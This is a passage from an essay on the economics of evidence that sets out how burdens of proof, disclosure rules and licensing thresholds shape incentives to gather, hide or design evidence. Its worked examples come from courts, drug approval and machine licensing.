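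The authority can check the inference by testing a sample of the machines it refused for lack of evidence. If well over two thirds are safe, it is being too suspicious. If well under two thirds are safe, more makers are hiding bad results than it thought.

A default against the better-informed party goes further, because that party loses whenever it shows nothing. The decision-maker no longer has to interpret each failure to produce evidence, but the default can encourage weak claims, since a claimant may win with only the basic file. A surge of such claims is a warning sign, especially if the losing defendants turn out to have had no more evidence than the claimants.

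Compulsory disclosure has the lowest loss in the table because it separates makers with bad results from those with none. But that figure leaves out the cost of finding, handing over and reading the evidence, and it holds only if makers obey. A maker with a bad result can still claim to have none, so the authority needs an independent record of which tests took place, such as the laboratories' logs. If the rule is working, about a fifth of the results the authority receives should be bad. If hardly any are, makers are probably hiding them. They might also have stopped running tests that could go badly.

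Compulsory disclosure also gives makers a reason to destroy bad results. Suppose a licence is worth 100 and the authority detects one in ten cases of destruction. If the only penalty is an adverse inference that leads to refusal, a maker loses nothing by destroying a report that would have led to refusal anyway, and it gains a 90 per cent chance of a licence. A fine would have to exceed 900 to make this unprofitable, or 100 if the authority detected half of the cases. Having laboratories send copies directly to the authority may therefore work better than a very large fine, which many makers could not pay and which might fall on someone who lost a file by accident.

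Heavy penalties also lead cautious firms to keep every document, at some expense, or to avoid writing things down. If people are afraid to create records, the files will be complete but contain very little. But if the penalties are too weak, records will tend to go missing just after an accident or a complaint.

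## Making it worthwhile to gather evidence

Before anyone can disclose or hide evidence, someone usually has to produce it by running a test, tracing a witness or reading through files. People who expect the same decision whatever they find will not bother. *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (Stephenson, 2011) describes the resulting trade-off for public bodies. The same rule often has to encourage people to gather information and also make good use of it, but the rule that makes the best use of existing information may give nobody enough reason to gather any.

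### Keeping weak cases away

Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, says that little is explained by the common textbook description of the burden of persuasion as a tie-breaker, under which the party carrying it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, because a court's probability will almost never be exactly 50 per cent. (Real fact-finders are less precise, which is how the judge in *Schaffer* could find the evidence evenly balanced.) Raising the threshold above 50 per cent would make the burden affect more cases, but it would not explain why the law should favour defendants if errors against either side are equally bad.

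Sanchirico's own explanation starts with the cost of hearings. A plaintiff who sues makes other people spend money, and the court learns whether the case was worth the expense only after hearing it. In his example, a hearing that costs $100,000 establishes for certain that the defendant owes $1. The plaintiff knew much more about her case before the hearing than the court did. The court can use her knowledge by announcing that anyone whose case turns out not to have been worth hearing will recover nothing. Plaintiffs with such cases will then not sue.

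To say which cases are worth hearing, let L be the amount the law would award if all the facts were known. After a hearing the court still has only a range of beliefs about L. Sanchirico measures the harm from a mistaken award as the gap between the award and L, in either direction. The best award is then the median, the amount that L is as likely to exceed as to fall below. He measures the spread of the court's beliefs as the average of L in the upper half of the range minus its average in the lower half. The average error that remains after the hearing is half this spread. Without a hearing the plaintiff gets nothing, so the average error is the average of L itself. Therefore:

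value of a hearing = average of L − spread / 2

The case was worth hearing if this value exceeds the cost of the hearing, so the court should announce the following rule:

award the median if spread < 2 × (average of L − cost of hearing); otherwise award nothing

Suppose a hearing costs 30. In one case, the court concludes that the plaintiff is owed between 40 and 60, with every amount equally likely. The spread is 55 − 45 = 10, so the hearing was worth 50 − 5 = 45, which is more than it cost, and she receives 50. In a second case, the court concludes that she is owed between 0 and 100, again with every amount equally likely. The best estimate is still 50, but the spread is 75 − 25 = 50, so the hearing was worth only 50 − 25 = 25, which is less than it cost, and she receives nothing. If she foresees this, she will not sue. If the hearing cost 20 in this second case, she would sue and receive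 50.

Many claims are all-or-nothing. If the plaintiff is owed either an amount D or nothing, and p is the probability that she is owed D, the same criterion becomes:

accept if p > 1/2 + cost of hearing / (2 × D)

When a hearing costs 30, a claim for 100 needs a probability above 65 per cent, while a claim for 1,000 needs one above only 51.5 per cent. A claim for less than 30 always fails. So for claims of this kind, the rule does amount to a raised threshold, and the cost of the hearing is the missing reason for raising it.

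Sanchirico concedes that real courts do not seem to vary the burden with the cost of a hearing or the size of the claim. His rule also requires the court to commit in advance. Once the court has heard a plaintiff whose claim could be worth anything from 0 to 100, the hearing's cost of 30 has already been spent, and awarding her 50 instead of nothing would halve the average error. She will stay away only if she believes that the court will still refuse to award her anything. Sanchirico thinks courts can make this threat credible because procedure and precedent bind them.

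Charging plaintiffs the full cost of a hearing would also keep weak cases out, but a successful plaintiff would then end up with less than she is legally owed. A licensing authority can charge more freely for inspections because it does not owe applicants compensation.

Most lawsuits settle, and Sanchirico adapts the rule to allow for this. Suppose a trial would cost the plaintiff 15 and the defendant makes a single settlement offer. If the court would award 50, the defendant can offer 35 and the plaintiff will accept. The court should therefore announce an award of 65, so that she settles for 50. Because settling is cheaper than a trial, more cases are worth bringing, and the court can tolerate a wider spread.

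Sanchirico's model has three important gaps. It assumes that plaintiffs know exactly what the court will conclude, leaves out the effort they put into preparing their cases, and counts only errors in the award, not effects on conduct. A firm that does a little harm to each of thousands of people might never face a suit under this rule, although the prospect of one would have made it more careful. In a later article, *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008), Sanchirico gave priority to the effect on conduct and found that when a dispute is about what one party did, placing the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive.

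### Stricter standards for the option a group prefers

Li's *A Theory of Conservatism* (2001) studies a group whose members gather evidence privately before choosing between two options. Each member's research takes effort but benefits the whole group, so they all do too little. Li finds that the group can do better by committing to a "conservative" rule. The group then rejects the option it initially favours unless the evidence for it is strong, even where weaker evidence would otherwise have been enough.

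A simplified example with one investigator shows why this helps. Five members of a panel each lose 10 if the panel misjudges whether a machine is safe. They think it is 60 per cent likely to be safe, so without further evidence they would approve it. One member can investigate at a personal loss of 4.5, with a 90 per cent chance of discovering the truth and a 10 per cent chance of learning nothing.

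If the panel will approve the machine when she finds nothing, investigating saves her an average of 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6, which is less than it costs. She therefore does not investigate, and the panel's expected loss is 5 × 0.4 × 10 = 20. If the panel instead commits to refusing the machine unless she finds that it is safe, a decision without evidence would be wrong 60 per cent of the time. Investigating then saves her an average of 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4, so she does it. The expected loss from mistakes falls to 3, or 7.5 including her costs.

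If she finds nothing, the panel will want to approve the machine after all, since it is still 60 per cent likely to be safe. If she expects the panel to do that, investigating would save her only 3.6, as before, and she will not investigate. The threat of rejection also has to be strong enough to make investigating worth its cost. If investigating cost 6, she would not do it under either rule, and the stricter rule would only raise the panel's loss from 20 to 30.

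Li's argument supports strict standards only for the decision a committee already favours. A hiring committee inclined to hire should require strong evidence for a candidate, and one inclined to reject should require strong evidence against. A panel that expects a machine to be unsafe would therefore have to threaten to approve it in doubtful cases. If the investigator still didn't investigate properly, the panel could approve an unsafe machine, which could be far worse than refusing a safe one. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, survey this kind of theory and conclude that apparent inefficiencies such as excessive caution, voting and delay can partly compensate for members' weak incentives.

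### Removing the safe middle option

An adviser who has not done the research can often avoid a serious mistake by recommending a middle option. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that forbidding middle options can be worthwhile, even when the adviser and the person relying on him agree on the best choice in every situation.

Suppose an adviser must recommend a low, middle or high setting for a machine. The right setting is low with probability 3/8, middle with probability 1/4 and high with probability 3/8. The adviser and his client each lose nothing if the choice is right, 4 if it is one step away and 16 if it is two steps away. The adviser can find out the right setting at his own expense.

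| Adviser's expected loss, before research costs | Middle option allowed | Middle option removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without research | 3 | 7 |
| With research | 0 | 1 |
| Saved by doing the research | 3 | 6 |

An uninformed adviser would always choose the middle option, while one who has done the research would want it only a quarter of the time, so removing it hurts the uninformed adviser much more. If the effort of research is equivalent to a loss of 3.5, the adviser does it only when the middle option is banned. The joint loss of adviser and client is then 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, compared with 6 if he does no research and chooses the middle option. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 5, he still does the research under the ban, but the joint loss rises to 7, so the ban has led to research that isn't worth the effort.

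In a more general version of the model, the best restriction removes choices close to the one an uninformed adviser would make and keeps the extremes. In one of Szalay's calculations, it removes only about 4.5 per cent of the range when every situation is equally likely, and about 17 per cent when nearly all the probability is at the two ends. If intermediate situations are rare enough, only the two extremes should remain. A restriction is pointless if the adviser would do the research anyway, and does more harm than good if he hardly cares about the outcome. The economist Bengt Holmström had earlier found that if the adviser and client have different aims, the client should forbid the extremes instead.

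Szalay suggests that this explains why a judge who has to go through the evidence herself must convict or acquit, with no verdict for inconclusive cases. The graded verdicts that Siegel and Strulovici recommend therefore have a drawback, since a judge who can give a lighter sentence in weaker cases has less reason to keep examining the evidence. This matters less where lawyers collect the evidence and a jury only listens. The argument also depends on nobody being able to reward the adviser for being right. If his reputation depends on his record, he may need no further incentive to gather evidence.

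### Two advocates or one investigator

Common-law trials rely on lawyers who each look for evidence on one side. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that this can cost less than hiring one neutral person to investigate both sides. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) set out the model in *Sequential Advocacy*. A decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. There may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither. Evidence for one side alone justifies choosing that side, while evidence for both cancels out and makes the status quo the best choice. The decision-maker can see the evidence but cannot write a contract that depends on it or on how hard anyone searched, so payments can depend only on the final decision.

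Suppose searching for evidence on either side costs 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of success. An advocate for A receives a fee only if the decision is A, which requires her to succeed and her opponent to fail. If both search, the probability of this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent, so a fee of about 42 just covers her costs on average. The same is true for the advocate for B, and the expected total paid to both is 20.

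A neutral investigator has to search on both sides. If the decision-maker pays him for the status quo, he can earn the fee by doing nothing. If she pays him for any change, searching on one side gives him a 40 per cent chance of the fee, and searching on both gives him a 48 per cent chance, because two successes cancel out. The second search adds 8 percentage points and costs him 10, so the fee has to be 125 to make it worthwhile. His expected pay is then 60, three times the advocates' total. Once each search has at least a 50 per cent chance of success, no fee will make him search on both sides. Even at lower chances, an investigator who can search one side first will stop as soon as he finds something, since further searching could only lose him the fee.

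The advantage depends mainly on the restriction on payments. A decision-maker who could pay the investigator directly for each piece of evidence would need advocates less. However, *Partisan Advocates* allows pay to depend on the information provided and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial experts. Beniers and colleagues' version also assumes that advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence, which real advocates have a strong incentive to do.

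Beniers and colleagues add that if the advocate for A finds evidence early, the advocate for B can no longer win and can at best restore the status quo. To keep her searching, the decision-maker has to pay advocates when the status quo is the outcome too, and so sometimes pays advocates who found nothing. Letting the advocates search in turn solves this, because the decision-maker can set the second advocate's fee after seeing what the first one found. The process then takes longer, or leaves each side less time to search. Government budgets often work this way, with ministries first arguing for more money and the finance ministry then looking for cuts.

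In a licensing system, the maker already advocates for its machine. If nobody else gains from finding a fault, the authority lacks the opposing advocate that an adversarial system requires.

### The case of the unidentified bus

In a standard puzzle in evidence law, a bus forces a driver off the road at night, and she cannot say which company's bus it was. The Blue company runs 80 per cent of the buses on that road and the Red company runs the rest. Blue is therefore 80 per cent likely to be responsible, but few lawyers think the driver should win on this figure alone. As with the rodeo spectators, the evidence is about a group and includes nothing specific to the event.

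One explanation is that accepting market share as proof would leave plaintiffs with no reason to look for better evidence. Suppose each victim is owed 100, and a search for witnesses and camera footage costs 10 and identifies the bus 60 per cent of the time. If market share is enough to win, a victim can collect 100 from Blue without searching. If it is not enough, a search brings her 60 on average, which is more than it costs, so she searches.

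But refusing the statistic may not make courts more accurate. In 100 such accidents, a court that accepts it makes Blue pay for 20 that Red caused. A court that refuses it makes the right company pay in 60 cases and leaves 40 victims with nothing. Refusal looks better if searches nearly always succeed. A court could also accept the statistic only from drivers who had searched and found nothing. Blue would then pay wrongly in just 8 of the 100 cases, but the court would need a way to check that the drivers had really searched.

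A stronger objection is that accepting the statistic gives *Blue* a reason to search for evidence. If its records would show where all its buses were, checking them would save it 100 in each case that Red caused, or an average of 20 per claim. If checking costs less than that average, Blue will do it, and the right company will pay every time. The argument for refusing the statistic therefore works only when the victim can find better evidence more cheaply than the company can.

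The other explanation is Dahlman's point about the rodeo, that a verdict based on statistics about a group gives nobody an added reason to behave well. If courts accept market share as proof, Red never pays for harm caused by an unidentified bus, however badly its drivers behave.

This explanation is less convincing for Blue. Blue does have a reason to be careful, because it pays for every accident in which nobody can identify the bus, and each accident its own drivers avoid saves it 100. But it also pays for Red's accidents, which it cannot prevent. A company could avoid this extra cost of running buses by keeping its share of the road below half.

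Unlike market share, the report of an eyewitness who is right 80 per cent of the time depends on which bus was there, so a court that follows the witness will make Red pay for 80 per cent of Red's accidents. A blood match also depends on who was actually involved, even though experts express its strength as a frequency in the population. The incentive explanation can therefore account for treating some probabilistic evidence differently from bare statistics. Demougin and Fluet defend exclusionary rules on a similar basis, although those rules concern a defendant's character and habits.

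Incentives do not fully explain the common unease about the bus case. Many people would still hesitate to allow the claim if no better evidence could exist and the verdict could not affect anyone's driving, even though incentives would then give no reason to refuse it. Always refusing such claims would also create a bad incentive, because companies would gain by running buses that nobody can tell apart.

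A licensing authority can properly start from figures about a whole class of machines when it judges one of them. But if it licensed every machine because 80 per cent of the class was safe, makers would gain nothing by building a safe machine or by testing it.

### Thresholds that stop people from investigating

A threshold can be so low or so high that nobody gathers evidence. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to the maker of a safe machine. A short trial costs 20, and a safe machine has a 90 per cent chance of passing it. A long trial costs 60, and a safe machine has only a 50 per cent chance of passing it.

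If the authority will license the machine without a trial, the maker will not pay for one. If the authority requires the short trial, the maker can expect to gain 90 − 20 = 70 and will run it. If it requires the long trial, the maker can expect to lose 10 and will not apply. The strictest rule therefore produces no more evidence than the most lenient one. The U.S. Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Addington*, that a state might never be able to meet the criminal standard.

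Both failures leave the authority with very little evidence, so the pattern of applications is a better sign of which one has occurred than the amount of evidence in each file. If the threshold is too low, many makers apply with almost nothing to show, and too many of the machines they sell turn out to be unsafe. If the threshold is too high, few makers apply.

The authority could also offer to pay for trials for a limited period. Makers who can get a licence without a trial will ignore the offer. If the threshold is too high, makers of safe machines will accept the offer, because a free trial is worth running for a 50 per cent chance of a licence. The authority may then not need to lower its threshold, and can look for a cheaper way to run the long trial.

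## Setting the threshold for a party that designs its own tests

Applicants often choose which tests to run. Drug companies design their own clinical trials, for example, and developers of AI models run many of their own evaluations. A party that chooses its own tests can shape the evidence in its favour even if it reports every result honestly.

### A prosecutor who chooses the investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge agree at the start that the defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. The judge thinks both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The judge knows what he chose, and he has to report the full outcome.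 (US prosecutors do have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused.)

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor does best with a less thorough investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants is exactly 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent.

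The prosecutor aims just at the threshold because stronger evidence would be wasted on the judge. If incriminated defendants were 60 per cent likely to be guilty, he could loosen the investigation a little, incriminate a few more innocent people and still get every conviction. He never lets a guilty defendant slip through, since that would only lose him convictions. The one limit on him is that a rational judge's beliefs must average out to her prior. Here she ends up at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages 30 per cent. In general:

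largest share of claims accepted = prior / threshold

The investigation doesn't help the judge. She wrongly convicts 30 people, and she would have made the same number of mistakes by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

### Raising the licensing threshold

If makers design their own tests, the licensing authority is in the judge's position. Assume for now that testing is free and that makers do not know whether their own machines are safe. In the original example, 30 of the 100 machines are safe, and the authority's losses from each kind of error imply a 75 per cent threshold. At that threshold, the best test for a maker passes all 30 safe machines and 10 of the unsafe ones. The authority licenses 40 machines and loses 10 × 3 = 30, the same amount it would lose by refusing everyone.

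The authority can reduce its loss by announcing a stricter threshold than its error costs justify. At a threshold of 90 per cent, makers have to design a test that only about 33 machines pass, of which 3.3 are unsafe, and the loss falls to 10. If the authority insists on certainty, makers will choose a test that passes only the safe machines, and the loss is zero. Makers will still run this test because a 30 per cent chance of a licence is better than none.

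The cost of testing limits how strict the authority can be. Suppose a test of any design costs 32 per cent of the value of a licence. A maker will pay for one only if the chance of passing is at least 32 per cent. That chance is 0.30 divided by the threshold, so makers stop testing once the threshold goes above 0.30/0.32, or 93.75 per cent.

| Threshold | Machines that pass, if makers test | Unsafe machines among them | Loss if tests are free | Loss if a test costs 0.32 of a licence |
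|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 93.75% | 32 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 31.6 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 30 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The best threshold is therefore 93.75 per cent. Going slightly over it is much worse than staying slightly under, so an authority that is unsure what tests cost should set it a little lower. If the cost of testing fell to 0.31 of a licence, the authority could raise the threshold to about 96.8 per cent and lose only 3. If the cost rose above 0.40, no maker would test even at a threshold of 75 per cent, and the authority would have to pay part of the bill or refuse everyone.

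These figures depend on several strong assumptions. Makers must believe that the authority will refuse a machine that is 80 per cent likely to be safe, even though licensing it would by then be the better decision. The authority must know the prior, the cost of testing and the design of each test. Makers must also be able to design a test as revealing as they like. If 90 per cent of safe machines and 10 per cent of unsafe ones passed the best available test, a machine that passed it once would be only 79 per cent likely to be safe, and a threshold of 90 per cent would exclude every maker.

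The most important assumption is that makers do not know whether their machines are safe. In the example, the test that just meets the 75 per cent threshold passes one unsafe machine in seven. A maker who knew its machine was unsafe would not pay 32 per cent of a licence's value for a 14 per cent chance of getting one. Only makers of safe machines would take the test, so every licensed machine would be safe without a stricter threshold.

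### Makers who know what they have built

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, builds a theory of approval on this kind of self-selection. A regulator commits to a statistical test. A company that already knows how good its product is then decides whether to pay for a trial. Call the chance that a bad product passes the false-positive rate. A trial of a bad product does not pay as long as

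false-positive rate ≤ cost of the trial / profit from approval

(At exact equality the company breaks even and, by assumption, doesn't take the test.) In the licensing example the limit is 32 per cent. It can be this high because no maker of an unsafe machine would take the test, so no unsafe machine could pass by mistake.

The rule also helps explain why statisticians first cap the false-positive rate, usually at 5 per cent, and only then try to pass as many good products as possible. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, points out that the relative harm of the two errors explains this practice poorly. In a simple model, the 5 per cent convention implies that a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If small mistakes count for less than large ones, the ratio is 102.

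Deterrence is a better explanation where the supply of bad proposals is almost unlimited. Anyone could think up thousands of worthless school reforms, and people would do so if testing them were profitable. A regulator willing to estimate the mix of good and bad proposals would set a somewhat lower threshold. A few slightly harmful products would get through, and good ones would have a better chance. But the mix is hard to estimate when an existing rule already keeps the regulator from seeing most of the bad proposals.

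Tetenov calculates the limit for drugs in a set of lecture slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017). Phase III, the last and largest stage of clinical trials, cost an average of $119.2 million, and the profit from an approved drug was about $802 million. Dividing the cost by the profit gives a limit of 14.9 per cent. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the limit to 2.7 per cent. A uniform 5 per cent rule would therefore be stricter than necessary for an average drug and too lenient for a bestseller. The estimate is rough because Tetenov had no profit figures for individual drugs. He instead used average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study had found to be about equal to profit.

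*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much damage a rule can do once it is past the limit. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5 per cent of ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million on a trial, so it does not run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent would make trials of ineffective drugs unprofitable again.

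They also calculated what a company could expect to earn by testing a placebo under simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) standards, if the trials cost $50 million in total:

| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1bn | Approval worth $10bn | Approval worth $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
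| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

The loosest standard is more lenient than the FDA's usual one, though the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. A real company would also face other checks before it could sell a placebo.

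This is a serious problem for the error-cost approach to drug approval. Isakov and colleagues calculated that the best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer drugs was around 25 per cent. If a trial costs $50 million, that rate would deter companies from testing worthless drugs only if approval were worth less than $200 million to them. Bates and colleagues make the same objection, that such calculations leave out how companies would respond. There is still a case for leniency towards drugs for deadly diseases, but the regulator would need another way to discourage companies from testing drugs they do not believe in.

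### Makers who are only partly sure

Few companies know for certain whether a drug works before they test it. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, extend the argument to companies with only a private opinion. A company will pay for a trial only if it puts its chance of approval at cost/profit or higher. The part of that chance that comes from having an ineffective drug and getting lucky cannot be larger than the false-positive rate. So if the company's opinion is sound:

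share of approved drugs that are ineffective ≤ false-positive rate × profit / cost

Setting the false-positive rate at a quarter of cost/profit keeps this share below 25 per cent. The licensing authority, which wants to be at least 75 per cent sure, would therefore set a rate of 0.32/4, or 8 per cent. It would not need to know that 30 of the 100 machines are safe, because a maker's willingness to pay for the test is evidence about the machine.

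On these figures, the two-trial standard limits ineffective drugs to 1.25 per cent of approvals when approval is worth $1 billion, and to 12.5 per cent when it is worth $10 billion. Bates and colleagues conclude that the FDA could relax its standard for typical drugs. They would not relax it so far that companies could expect to profit from testing ineffective drugs, because companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidate drugs for each one that reaches Phase III, and might then put many of them into trials.

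Companies can be wrong about their own products, but the 2023 paper argues that, whatever they believe, either few of the approved drugs are ineffective or the companies are losing money as a group. Drug companies have stayed in business for a long time, which suggests that few of the approved drugs are ineffective. The same inference would be wrong for a young industry whose investors are willing to fund years of losses.

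Partly informed makers may also design the test. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, finds that their private knowledge can help or hurt the authority, depending on whether good or bad results cost more. In a clinical trial, bad news usually costs more because the company has to treat the patients who do not recover. Confident companies then choose more revealing trials to set themselves apart, and the regulator learns more than it would if everyone knew what each company knew. But for an entrepreneur who pays engineers a bonus for every feature that works, good news is expensive. If it is expensive enough, confident and doubtful entrepreneurs may all run the same uninformative demonstration, and the investor can learn less than if the entrepreneurs had known nothing in advance.

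### Who decides when testing stops

A maker that can choose when to stop an ordinary test does not need to design a clever one. Suppose testing is free and proceeds in small steps, with every result reported, and the maker continues until its machine is 75 per cent likely to be safe, then applies for a licence. All 30 safe machines eventually reach that threshold, and so do 10 unsafe ones that have a lucky run. The outcome is the same as before, with the authority losing 30. If the authority decided when to stop, it could make the maker continue testing past the lucky run.

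The economists Henry and Ottaviani study this kind of step-by-step research. As Tetenov describes their model, the company and the regulator share the same beliefs about whether the product is good, and the regulator controls the research only indirectly, through its approval rule. That control is limited when each step costs money, because a company will give up after enough bad results. A stricter rule makes it give up sooner, so some good products never reach the threshold.

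When companies know whether their drug works, letting them choose when to stop a trial creates a different problem. A conventional test has a 5 per cent false-positive rate only if the company looks at the data once. If the company can check after every batch of patients and stop when the results look favourable, a useless drug has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the comparison with cost/profit no longer holds.

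Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, work out which rewards still keep bad products away. The regulator needs a running score of the evidence, such as a likelihood ratio, whose average for a bad product is at most 1 no matter when the company stops. The chance that a bad product's score *ever* reaches a level a is then at most 1/a. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator should require a score of at least 100. Whenever the company chooses to stop, a bad drug then has at most a 1 per cent chance of approval, which is again cost/profit.

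The regulator can also approve a drug in stages within the same budget. It could open a market worth $200 million at a score of 40 and another worth $500 million at a score of 100. A company with a bad drug could then expect at most 200/40 + 500/100 = $10 million, which is no more than it paid to enter. Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays once at the start and nothing for further data, which suits a trial with high set-up costs better than one where each patient is expensive.

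### Tests that the authority cannot see

All of these rules assume that the authority knows how many tests were run. Tetenov notes that if a bad product is not worth testing once, it is also not worth testing many times to submit the best result. This holds if every attempt costs the full amount, but when repeats cost less and failures can be hidden, deterrence depends on the cost of one more attempt. Suppose the company that stayed away when approval was worth $100 million can repeat its $10 million trial for only $2 million and hide its failures. If it keeps testing until it passes, it is certain to win approval and needs 20 attempts on average, which cost $10 million + 19 × $2 million = $48 million, less than half of what approval is worth.

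A maker might instead test in private and be able to prove only certain things about the result. In an example from *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), a sender and a receiver both start out thinking that a claim is 25 per cent likely to be true. The sender gains 1 if the receiver ends up thinking the claim is at least 40 per cent likely, and 3 if she ends up thinking it is at least 80 per cent likely. If the tests were public, the sender would choose one that leaves the receiver at either zero or 80 per cent.

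If the tests are private and the sender can prove only that the claim is at least 50 per cent likely, the receiver can't rely on the sender to run the 80 per cent test. The sender could secretly switch to an easier test, pass it more often and show the same proof. The receiver therefore assumes the least that the proof allows, and the sender runs a test that only just qualifies for that proof. The sender's average gain drops from 0.94 to 0.5. A proof of "at least 90 per cent" would raise it to 0.83. The receiver would also learn more, even compared with public tests, because with public tests the sender would stop at 80 per cent.

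The receiver does best when the sender can present only conclusive evidence. Inconclusive results are then worthless, so the sender finds out the truth and discloses it if it is favourable. If a laboratory certified only machines it knew to be safe, the licensing authority could keep its 75 per cent threshold and do as well as if it had committed to demanding certainty. But under either arrangement, makers would not test their machines if tests cost 0.32 of a licence's value.

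Arieli and Stewart (2026) assume in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* that the maker can show any selection of genuine results. The number of tests it can run depends on its money, time and supply of patients, which the authority cannot observe. In their example, half of all products are good, and the authority wants to be 75 per cent sure that a product is good. Suppose that half of makers can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth three, and so on. Each maker repeats a test that every good product passes and 20 per cent of bad ones pass, and shows a single pass if it has one. If makers ran the test only once, a pass would make the product 83 per cent likely to be good. But with repeated testing a third of bad products pass at least once, so the probability is 75 per cent.

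So the maker ends up exactly at the threshold, as if it had committed to one public test and reported the result. Arieli and Stewart find that, under fairly general conditions, a sender can do as well as this without committing to anything. Their result concerns the sender's best equilibrium and depends on how strictly one defines an equilibrium. They note that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025) use a stricter definition to study a sender that commits to a public experiment but can repeat it, and find conditions under which the sender does worse than it would with one public test.

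An authority that took passes at face value would do worse. Makers could then use an easier test, which a third of bad products pass on each attempt. Half of the bad products would eventually pass, and a product with a pass would be only 67 per cent likely to be good. Jin and colleagues found that many people are not sceptical enough about missing information, so this mistake is realistic.

### Registration and full reporting

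The usual remedy is to make people declare their tests in advance. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, the major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. Companies must also submit the design of a drug trial to the FDA beforehand, and departing from the design invalidates the study.

Registering the design stops a maker from secretly switching to an easier test. Requiring the maker to report every result stops it from hiding failures, so the company that needed 20 attempts would have to show the other 19. A weaker rule, which Arieli and Stewart attribute to Lou (2023), requires anyone who discloses one result to disclose all earlier ones. That still lets a maker stop after a lucky run. The registered plan therefore has to include the stopping rule, or the authority has to use a score that remains valid no matter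 when the maker stops.

Neither remedy stops a maker from aiming at the threshold. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor reports everything and the judge still gains nothing. If the licensing authority introduced a perfect registry but kept its threshold at 75 per cent, makers who did not know whether their machines were safe would register the test that passes 10 unsafe machines, and the loss would still be 30. The authority could notice this from the machines it had licensed, because about a quarter of all of them would turn out to be unsafe. If makers were not aiming at the threshold, only the borderline machines would be unsafe that often.

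Makers can also rehearse in private before they register anything. A maker who did not know its type then learns it. This may help the authority, because a maker whose machine fails in rehearsal will not take the real test if the registered test's false-positive rate is below cost/profit. But a maker can also learn from rehearsals how to pass that test with an unsafe machine. The actual false-positive rate is then higher than the registered one, and the authority may have to keep some details of the test secret.

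## Deciding whether to bind oneself, and making the rule hold

Some of the rules described so far work only if people believe that the decision-maker will follow them even when it later thinks a different decision would be better. The licensing authority gains from demanding 93.75 per cent certainty only if makers expect it to refuse a machine that is 80 per cent likely to be safe. Such a promise is hard to keep, and keeping it does harm if the rule turns out to be bad. In many disputes over existing evidence, the promise is unnecessary.

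### Why a promise may add nothing

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) imagine a dean who wants to pay each professor what they are worth. Of the 100 professors, 50 have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. Another 25 have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The last 25 have bad evidence, such as a rejection letter, and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but not fake it.

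If the dean sets salaries after seeing the evidence, professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news hide it, so she pays everyone who shows nothing that group's average value, (50 × 60 + 25 × 30)/75 = 50.

Suppose she can instead announce binding salaries in advance. A candidate with a rejection letter will show it only if she pays him at least as much for showing it as for staying silent. But she wants to know who has a letter only so that she can pay him less. The best she can do is to pay 50 in both cases, as she would have without the announcement.

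Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, give the general reason. The decision-maker treats people alike when she can't tell them apart. Anyone better than the average of such a group would want to distinguish himself from it, so he must lack the evidence to do so, and a promise from her can't supply it. Someone worse than average might have evidence that distinguishes him, but he would show it only for a reward, which she doesn't want to give him.

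This reasoning depends on three conditions. The facts and the evidence must already exist, so that the rule cannot change them. The party must want the same thing, such as a higher salary or a licence, whatever the truth is. And the decision-maker must want the decision to fit the facts and prefer a small error to a large one.

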